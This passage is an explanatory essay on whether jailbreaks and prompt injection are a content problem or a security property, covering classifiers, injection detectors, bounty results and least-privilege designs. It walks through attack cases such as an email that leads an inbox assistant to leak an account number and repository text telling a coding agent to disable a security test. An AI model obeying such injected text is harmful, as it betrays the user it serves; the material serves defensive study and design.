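# Jailbreaks and prompt injection: a content category or a security property

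## What jailbreaks and prompt injections are, and the two ways of seeing them

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a user might talk a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if its user or developer had written it, such as an email that causes the recipient's AI assistant to forward private files.

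People who defend against these attacks disagree about what kind of problem they face. Some see the problem as harmful text, which a good enough model or filter should recognise and block. Others see it as a design fault in the system around the model, and want to limit what that system can do regardless of what the model has read. The disagreement stems from how a model receives its input.

### One sequence of text

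A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from all those before it. A company that builds a product on a model first writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. These might say that the model is a bank's support assistant and must not discuss other customers. The user's request comes next, followed by the text of any document the user attaches. The model receives all of this as one sequence, so developers mark each part with role tags (system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning) and train the model to rank them. The system prompt is meant to outrank the user, and the model should use text from outside sources as information but never follow instructions in it.

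The tags are only more tokens, though, and training makes the model tend to respect them but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how strong this tendency is. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a small probe to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only their effect. They then ran it over a harmless conversation about gardening and found that its scores depended almost entirely on the style of the text. Text in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was relabelled as the user's words.

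Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that injected text succeeded in 2% of the cases where their probe measured the least confusion about the text's source, and in 70% of those where it measured the most. This result is a correlation, but they also reworded one family of attacks to keep the argument and remove the style. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, which is decent evidence that style is the main cause of the attacks' success.

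A plain chatbot can only return text. An agent also has tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs when the model asks for them: search a mailbox, run some code, pay a bill. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, lay out the cycle that most agents follow:

1. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request.
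2. It may fetch background material from a database.
3. It may reason about what to do next.
4. The model writes a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the values to give it.
5. The surrounding software runs the call.
6. The result goes into the same sequence as everything else, and the cycle starts again from the second step.

The survey treats the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and databases and training data as somewhere in between. All of them sit in one memory and influence the next tool call. An agent therefore reads a lot of text that nobody on the user's side wrote, and what it writes in response has real-world effects.

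Suppose an assistant can read its user's inbox, look up the user's bank account number, and fetch web pages. The user asks for a summary of the new mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to look up the account number and send it to an outside address. The assistant can do this without a tool for sending messages, because every request for a web page passes some text to whoever runs the site. The email enters the sequence as a tool result, after the user's request. If the model follows the instruction, it writes two tool calls that look like any others, the software runs them, and the stranger receives the number, while the user still gets the summary they asked for.

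In another case, a person using a chatbot with no tools wants help that the developer has forbidden and keeps trying until the model provides it. No stranger is involved. The user gets what they asked for, and the danger lies in the answer itself.

### Willison's distinction, and why the terms run together

The attack on the assistant is an indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker planted the text in something the model would later read, such as an email, a web page, a file or a tool result. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. The chatbot's user, by contrast, carried out a jailbreak.

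The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 and has since worked to keep it distinct from jailbreaking. He set out the argument in March 2024 in *Prompt injection*, his running series of blog posts (Willison, 2025). He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. For him, the defining feature of an injection is that an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training, whereas an injection targets an application built on the model.

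He thinks the difference matters because the stakes differ. A jailbreak, he wrote, usually results in an embarrassing screenshot, and the theoretical worst case is real help with a crime. The damage from an injection depends entirely on what the application can do. Tricking a translation app into writing pirate poetry hurts nobody, but tricking an assistant that can read and send private mail could do real harm. The difference also matters to buyers of security products, because a detector trained on jailbreaks may catch a request for a napalm recipe but miss a request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a given address. The text of the second request isn't harmful, and an employee might regularly send the same request to their own assistant.

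His low estimate of jailbreaks now looks wrong. Willison (2026) recorded that in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by shutting both off for all customers. The company understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, which it described as narrow. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the government's report, thought the behaviour in it was "the model working as intended" for defenders. Even if she was right, a government was now willing to take a product off the market over a jailbreak. The distinction still holds, because it depends on whose text the model follows and not on how bad the outcome is.

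The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections is harder to maintain in practice, because many products enforce their rules through the system prompt. A user who talks the model out of those rules has jailbroken it by direct injection. Willison grants this overlap, and also that jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, wrote that he had long considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection, until a conversation on X changed his mind. OWASP, the non-profit behind a widely used ranking of software risks, still counts jailbreaking as essentially a subset of injection, according to SC Media. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, discusses jailbreaks under direct prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when its text impersonates a more privileged role. A figure for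 "prompt injection" may therefore include many cases in which the user wrote the attack, so it is worth checking who wrote the text before comparing two such figures.

### Who attacks, and who suffers

NIST notes that a third party carries out an indirect prompt injection and that the victim is often the model's own user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Some remedies therefore fit only one of the two. A provider can ban users who jailbreak its model, but it would make no sense to ban a user for receiving an email that contains an injection.

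| Case | Kind of attack | Who attacks | Who suffers | Where the harm lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets forbidden help from a chatbot | Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation | Text |
| A user gets an agent to break into someone's computer | Jailbreak | The user | The computer's owner | Action |
| A visitor makes a translation app write poems | Direct injection | The visitor | The app's developer, slightly | Text |
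| A web page makes a chatbot recommend a fraudulent product | Indirect injection | The page's author | The user | Text |
| A job applicant hides an instruction in a CV | Indirect injection | The applicant | The employer and rival applicants | Text, then a decision based on it |
| An email makes an assistant send out an account number | Indirect injection | The sender | The user | Action |

The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It is hard to classify as harm through text or harm through action, because the screening tool produces only a score, which is text, but a recruiter who trusts the score will act on it. The fraudulent recommendation is hard to classify for the same reason. Jailbreaks mostly do harm through text, and injections into agents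 mostly through actions. Arguments on both sides tend to rely on those typical cases, but not every case fits the pattern.

### What has to be true for the system to be safe?

Under the content framing, the system is safe if harmful text does not get through. Either the model ignores the instruction in the stranger's email and refuses the user who wants forbidden help, or a classifier (a model that scores text for signs of harm or attack) blocks the text on its way in or out. This approach is attractive because the same kind of machinery covers every row of the table, and the assistant can still do everything it could before for an honest user.

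On the security framing, a system is safe if the worst an attacker can do is tolerable even when the model is completely fooled. David C relays a rule for this from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Once the inbox assistant has read the stranger's email, it can do only what the stranger could do. The stranger cannot look up the user's account number, so the assistant can't either, even if the email fools it completely. But an assistant that loses its tools whenever it reads email is much less useful.

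Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that injection into an agent with tools is "an authorization problem, not a content problem". They also call a chatbot that says something harmful a content failure, which concedes some cases to the content view. When the answer is itself the harm, there may be no later action for a security design to stop.

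OWASP has moved towards the security view. In its August 2026 list, it advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The list ranks injection first among risks for the third year running, although it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried it yet.

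### The confused deputy

The security framing is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

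A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority "stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. He rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in its own directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep a list and add each new one. The code was correct until the company granted the extra permission.

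Hardy's story is hard to fit into the content framing because the user's input was just a valid file name. The harm came from combining that name with a permission the user did not have, so inspecting the name alone would not have revealed it. The inbox assistant is in a similar position because it holds the user's authority over the account while a stranger supplies the destination. Hardy could fix his compiler by having each request carry the specific permission it relied on, but a language model has no dependable way of keeping its sources apart. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", whose designers should reduce the risk and the damage instead of waiting for a complete fix. On this view, a team that connects a model to a tool should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the tool.

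### The attacker who adapts

Tests of either approach usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attacks that achieve what the attacker wanted or the share of targets breached within a stated number of attempts. These two rates can differ greatly in the same test. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for indirect injection in coding tasks: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. They describe this as a failure probability that climbs towards certainty, but the figures don't quite support that. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, which is 38% at ten and over 99% at a hundred. The measured rate at a hundred is much lower, so some targets presumably resist however often the attacker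 tries.

Security engineers assume an adaptive attacker. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard, this attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows how the system works, including its defences, and can revise the attack until it succeeds. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. Willison says that 99% is a failing grade in application security, although a program that works 99% of the time on typical inputs may be perfectly good in other settings. The standard is stricter in security because an attacker picks the inputs and can reuse a successful one against every other customer of the same product.

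Testing a system against a fixed list of known attacks shows a developer how it handles those attacks and not much else. Willison summarises an October 2025 test in which researchers from several leading labs attacked twelve published defences. PIGuard, a detector, held up best against automated adaptive attacks. None of the fixed attacks got past it, but 71% of attacks did when an automated attacker could adjust its attempts.

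The same standard applies to systems that limit actions. There, the attacker has to find something harmful that the fixed permissions already allow, rather than words that a detector misclassifies.

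## The case for recognising and blocking harmful text

The best argument for the content framing is that a rule about permitted actions cannot stop some harmful answers. A chatbot that explains how to purify a nerve agent is producing text, which it is permitted to do for every customer. Telling that answer apart from a chemistry lesson requires reading it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a filter that should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. Both leave the system by the same route and differ only in meaning.

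Filters also have a practical advantage, because developers can add one to a product without redesigning it. Meta publishes a free set of filters for AI agents called LlamaFirewall. Chennabasappa, one of its developers, says in Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* that it works with "any AI system, open or closed", so long as developers can add security tools to that system. Meta writes in its own summary, *LlamaFirewall* (2025), that agents badly need such a monitor because no deterministic solution exists, meaning one that guarantees a given attack will fail. That was probably too strong, since three months later Microsoft (2025) described designs that give guarantees in particular settings. But a team with a finished product may be unable to rebuild it around one of those designs, and it can install a filter now.

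Filters are also quick to fix. When a new attack appears, the developer can revise the written policy, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

### Building a classifier from a written policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how to build such a filter in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind Anthropic's post. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many forbidden requests. They reason that a novice trying to make such a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to nearly all of a long series of questions, and can't check the answers. A technique that gets one answer is therefore much less useful to that person than one that gets them all.

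Sharma and colleagues start with a written policy, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, it forbids content such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals or scale up their production. It permits content such as lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry. They consider the permitted categories essential because these keep the classifier from refusing everything that sounds like chemistry.

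A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developer translates and paraphrases this material and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model uses descriptions of known techniques to generate new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. This gives the developer a large labelled collection without having to wait for examples from real attackers.

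Two classifiers learn from this collection, and both are themselves language models. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer while the main model is still writing it, which is harder, because it has to judge an answer it has only partly seen. After *t* tokens it estimates

p(harmful | tokens 1 to *t*),

the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given what has appeared so far. Training penalises a poor estimate at every value of *t*, so the classifier learns to raise its score early. If the score crosses a threshold at any point, the system stops the answer there.

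When the classifier is in use, the highest score so far decides the outcome, and a later low score can't restore an answer that the system has already cut off. Training on that running maximum would match this, but the classifier would learn from only one token in each answer, which makes learning unstable. Sharma and colleagues begin by training on a separate score at every token and shift gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

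The developer still has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as homework questions. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests blocked. For example, the rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Those limits are a judgement about how much annoyance is acceptable, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones.

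### What the first version stopped, and what it cost

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. About 183 actively took part, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful attacker got six answers at full detail, across several reports.

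An error in the surrounding software caused what first looked like a universal jailbreak in one report. The output classifier worked, but the software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised its flag.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking that much should make a filter hard to get past, but it also makes the product unsellable. The paper's much lower figures for refusals and added computation come from a later version, which had smaller classifiers and a policy that covered only chemical weapons. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference small enough to be chance, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Automated attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against it and 86% of the time against the same model without it.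 With the prototype's broader policy, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. People spent thousands of hours attacking the unusable prototype, but the paper reports only automated tests of the usable version.

The classifiers clearly prevented more harmful answers than safety training did. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time. Safety training reduced this only to 14%, while an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until little of the harmful meaning was left.

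In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight questions. Then four people did, and Anthropic judged one of their techniques a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

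Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have retrained them after the first success. Both points seem fair, though the first matters less for an attacker who knows enough chemistry to judge an answer, and retraining depends on the developer learning about the attack, which someone who wants a weapon won't report.

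### The 2026 successor

By 2026, further testing had shown that some attacks could get past this design by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own, although the two together were plainly dangerous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request.

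Attacks of this kind make the answers the attacker gets worse. Two of them cut the score of Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's stronger models, on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues aren't much reassured by this, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance even less.

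The exchange classifier increased computation by half because it ran a larger model on every answer. To reduce this, the researchers split the work into two stages. The first uses little compute and checks all traffic, passing anything doubtful to a larger second stage, which makes the decision. The first stage can flag too much because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In an early version, the first stage was a small language model that passed on about 10% of traffic.

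The final version replaces that small model with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the guarded model's internal activity. (Ye and colleagues used the same kind of tool to measure role confusion.) At each token the guarded model has already computed a long list of numbers, *x*, on its way to choosing the next word. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

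p(harmful) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because the guarded model has done the hard part, this costs almost nothing. For one open model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

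The probe's training labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would therefore push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training towards the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so it can still score the opening as safe. They also average scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block.

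When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The pair does better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers produce more similar scores, so adding a second classifier helps less than adding a probe.

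Cunningham and colleagues tested each design in a bounty programme with eight target questions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one technique got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Techniques that answered all eight questions | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
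| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifier stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to computing and cuts refusals by 87%. The saving in computing is very large, but the 87% is measured against the 0.38% refusal rate published in 2025. The paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third. The two middle designs refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

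The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts makes it look, because testers found so few flaws. If the final system had been as weak as the older design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers also faced different questions and rewards in different rounds. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The newer designs are probably harder to break, but a bounty programme can miss flaws.

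### Where Fable 5 draws the line

Writing a policy on weapons chemistry is fairly easy, because few people have an innocent need to scale up production of a nerve agent. Computer security is much harder, because someone looking for a vulnerability in a program may want to fix it.

Anthropic met this problem with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Classifiers are one of the main safeguards that separate the two. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained new classifiers on examples of forbidden security conversations and on attacks from automated testers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system at launch handed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. False alarms are less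 annoying this way because the user still gets a reply.

The policy sorts security work into four categories, which Anthropic has published with examples.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block for now |
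| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A large fraction of blocked requests are in the low-risk category by design. If requests lay on a line from plainly safe to plainly dangerous, Anthropic would set the classifier's boundary on the safe side of where danger begins, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls the gap between these two points the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary lands in this margin and unlocks something nearly harmless. The drawback is that the system also blocks reasonable requests from honest users. Anthropic made the margin larger for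 Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic places the bypass that led to the June shutdown in this strip. In about two weeks, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The episode is good evidence that a developer can repair a filter quickly. However, the 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it tells us little about how well the classifier will block the next one.

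The high-risk category is harder to fit into the content framing. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems as a burglar would, but with the client's permission. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't determine this from the text, because anyone can claim to have permission. So Anthropic blocks these requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate. Such limits would be access controls, which belong to the security framing. The text doesn't fully determine the line between the two dual-use categories either, because that line depends partly on what rival models can do. The same request could move from one category to the other when a competitor releases a better model.

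Biology raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, reasoning that a crude filter would let everybody else use the model weeks or months sooner. It then rewrote the policy with advice from experts, retrained the classifier, and in August 2026 announced that biology requests were falling back to a weaker model about 85% less often in its tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, but requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still don't, so professional researchers have to wait for an access programme, as penetration testers do.

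### Detectors for prompt injection

The same machinery used to screen for dangerous weapons knowledge can also screen for injections, but the target is then text intended to take control of the model.

Meta has changed what its detectors look for. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced Prompt Guard, a small model with 86 million parameters that labelled jailbreaks and indirect injections separately. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes its successor, which comes in two sizes and uses only two labels, benign and malicious. Hugging Face's copy of the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, says Meta dropped the injection label because it was "too broad to be useful". The new version labels text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override the developer's or user's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work.

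This gives the detector a clear but narrow target. Willison's request to forward the sales figures, for example, can be written without an explicit override. It would then be benign under Meta's definition, but an assistant might still obey it.

On the attacks it covers, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in Meta's private English test at a false positive rate of 1%. The first version caught 21.2% at the same rate. Their scores on AUC, a common measure that averages performance over every possible threshold, are almost identical, at 0.998 for the newer model and 0.987 for the first version, so a buyer who saw only AUC would miss the difference that matters in use.

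Meta also tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool-using tasks with planted injections, which measures both task completion and attack success. With the threshold set so that the agent lost 3% of its usefulness, the larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks, compared with 22.2% for the best of three competitors. Meta warns in the model card that adversaries may develop attacks to get past the detector.

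Microsoft sells a similar detector, Prompt Shields, as a setting in its cloud platform. One scan checks what the user types for attempts to get round the system's rules, and another checks documents, emails and tool results for hidden instructions. Customers can have the detector block the text it flags or only annotate it, and Microsoft suggests that those who get too many false alarms choose annotation or exempt trusted sources. Microsoft trains the classifier on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. But Microsoft describes the product as probabilistic and says it designs its own systems so that an injection the detector misses should still do no harm.

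False alarms are a common problem for injection detectors, partly because many of them learn to react to particular words. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025), who work for a company that sells such detectors, describe a prompt labelled as a jailbreak in a public test set. The user asked for help translating a historical novel, saying it was for a class assignment, but also told the model to override all previous requests. Datta and Rajasekar consider the label a mistake. Under Meta's definition it would arguably be correct, so two detectors could both work as intended and still classify this prompt differently.

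Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, measured the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms, using small models that can run on a local computer. When asked to judge whether a text was an injection, Google's Gemma 3 caught 96% of 5,000 emails from an injection contest, but it also flagged 42% of 330 harmless prompts that contained suspicious-sounding words. They then had one copy of the model argue that the text was an attack, another argue that it was harmless, and a third give the verdict. This reduced false alarms to 26%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught to 74%. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, asked directly, flagged only 1% of the harmless prompts but caught only 17% of the attacks. The attacks were fixed, so an attacker who adapted to these detectors would presumably do better against all of them.

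### Why most alarms are false

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low. Whether it is low enough depends on how rare attacks are.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 99 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 alarms in total, fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general, if *b* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

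share of alarms that are real = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on *f* than on *r*. Catching every attack would add only one true alarm to the 99. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would remove about 9,500 false alarms and leave about 500, so about one alarm in six would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless prompt in 10,000.

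Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refused 0.05% of all live traffic, including anything it refused correctly. If nearly all live traffic was harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. That is much lower than a 1% detector's rate, and it is the main reason a company can leave the system switched on for everyone. The two-stage design also helps, because the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and hardly any of those users notice.

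False alarms are a bigger problem for agents that read long documents. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a 10,000-token report must be split into 20 segments. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 18% of harmless reports would trigger at least one false alarm, compared with about 1% of reports if the chance were 0.05%. Segments of the same report are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a developer who tests a detector only on short prompts will probably underestimate how often it interrupts real work.

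The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Sending a harmless question to a slightly weaker model does little harm, while halting an agent halfway through a long task may waste the whole task. An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting against a user. Anthropic suggests watching for people who set off its classifiers repeatedly, which makes sense for jailbreaks because an attacker usually needs many attempts and most customers will rarely set them off. It works less well for virologists and penetration testers, whose ordinary work sets off the same classifiers every day.

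## The case for limiting what the system can do

Even if a detector catches 99% of attacks, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. People who treat these attacks as a security problem therefore assume that the model will at some point do what an attacker's text tells it to do, and they plan around what the attacker would gain.

With the inbox assistant, the stranger would gain a lot. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, defines three terms for assessing this. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, change or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible when the controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the worst thing it can finish before an independent person or system has to make a decision. Nobody has to approve anything the inbox assistant does, so its maximum completed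 effect is the theft of the account number. A better filter would make that theft less frequent but would not reduce the harm each time it happened.

The guide also describes a coding agent asked to fix a bug. The code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may treat these instructions as legitimate, but it can only propose changes, not merge them into the product, and separate rules block the package. The agent might waste time or propose a harmful change, but that change does not reach customers.

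### Rules from the 1970s

These ideas come from research on multi-user computers. Narisetty and colleagues trace how the ideas carry over to agents, starting with the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975.

One of these is least privilege: each component gets only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that summarises mail needs the inbox but not the account number or the freedom to fetch any web page, and removing either of those defeats the attack whatever the email says. But tomorrow the user may ask the same assistant to pay a bill. Permissions therefore have to be set for each task, not for the product as a whole, and OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task. An example in its guide is an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay that vendor,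 and the amount is within its limit, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. This problem arises without an attacker, because the agent's permission is broader than its task.

Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles concern how a system checks permissions. Complete mediation means checking every action, however late in a session it occurs. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing anything that isn't explicitly allowed.

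A reference monitor puts these principles into practice. James Anderson, who described it in the 1970s, required that it check every action, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to verify. In the inbox assistant, the monitor would sit between the model and its tools. When the model writes a call to fetch a web page, the monitor compares the address with a list of permitted sites. It never reads the email, so it blocks an unlisted address even if the email has led the model to request it.

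Each condition matters. If the assistant's summaries can contain images that load from the web without passing the monitor, the account number can leak through them. If the assistant can edit the list of permitted sites, so can anyone who fools it. And if the monitor is itself a language model, nobody can verify it, and an attacker may be able to fool it too.

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s, deals with what should happen after a program reads something unreliable. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level. Write *i*(*s*) for the level of a program *s* and *i*(*d*) for the level of some data *d*. In the version that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, there are two rules:

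- after *s* reads *d*, the level of *s* becomes min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*d*));
- *s* may write to *d* only if *i*(*s*) ≥ *i*(*d*).

Suppose the user's request has level 2 and a stranger's email has level 0. The assistant starts at level 2. Once it has read the email, its level is min(2, 0) = 0. If changing the user's bank records requires level 2, the monitor blocks that change, however confidently the model predicts that the user wants it. Only a trusted source can then authorise the change, for example if the user approves the action.

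Biba's model protects data from damage but not from theft, so the two rules, read literally, would let the assistant leak the account number. An assistant at level 0 may still read data at level 2 and write to the stranger's website, which is also at level 0. Narisetty and colleagues prevent this by requiring high integrity for sends and payments.

The bigger drawback is that reading can only lower the level. After the assistant reads one newsletter from an unknown sender, even a harmless one, it can't pay a bill unless the user or another trusted source approves the payment. Much of the later work on agents tries to avoid this by separating the part of the agent that reads from the part that acts.

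### The NCSC's advice

In his December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells designers to concentrate on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system does. He also relays a rule from Willison and Bista that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it reads. This rule is stricter than Biba's, which would still let an assistant at level 0 look up the account number.

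If the assistant reads text from several parties, it should presumably keep only the permissions that all of them share. For an ordinary inbox, that leaves very little, but the assistant can still write the summary, since any stranger can already put text in front of the user by sending an email. The rule therefore permits the task the user asked for and blocks the theft.

David C thinks one content method, marking outside text as data, is worthwhile because it makes injection harder. He is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He advises designers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and a run of failed calls may reveal the attack before it works. He also says the people who own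 the risk should know that some of it will remain. If they can't tolerate that, he writes, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

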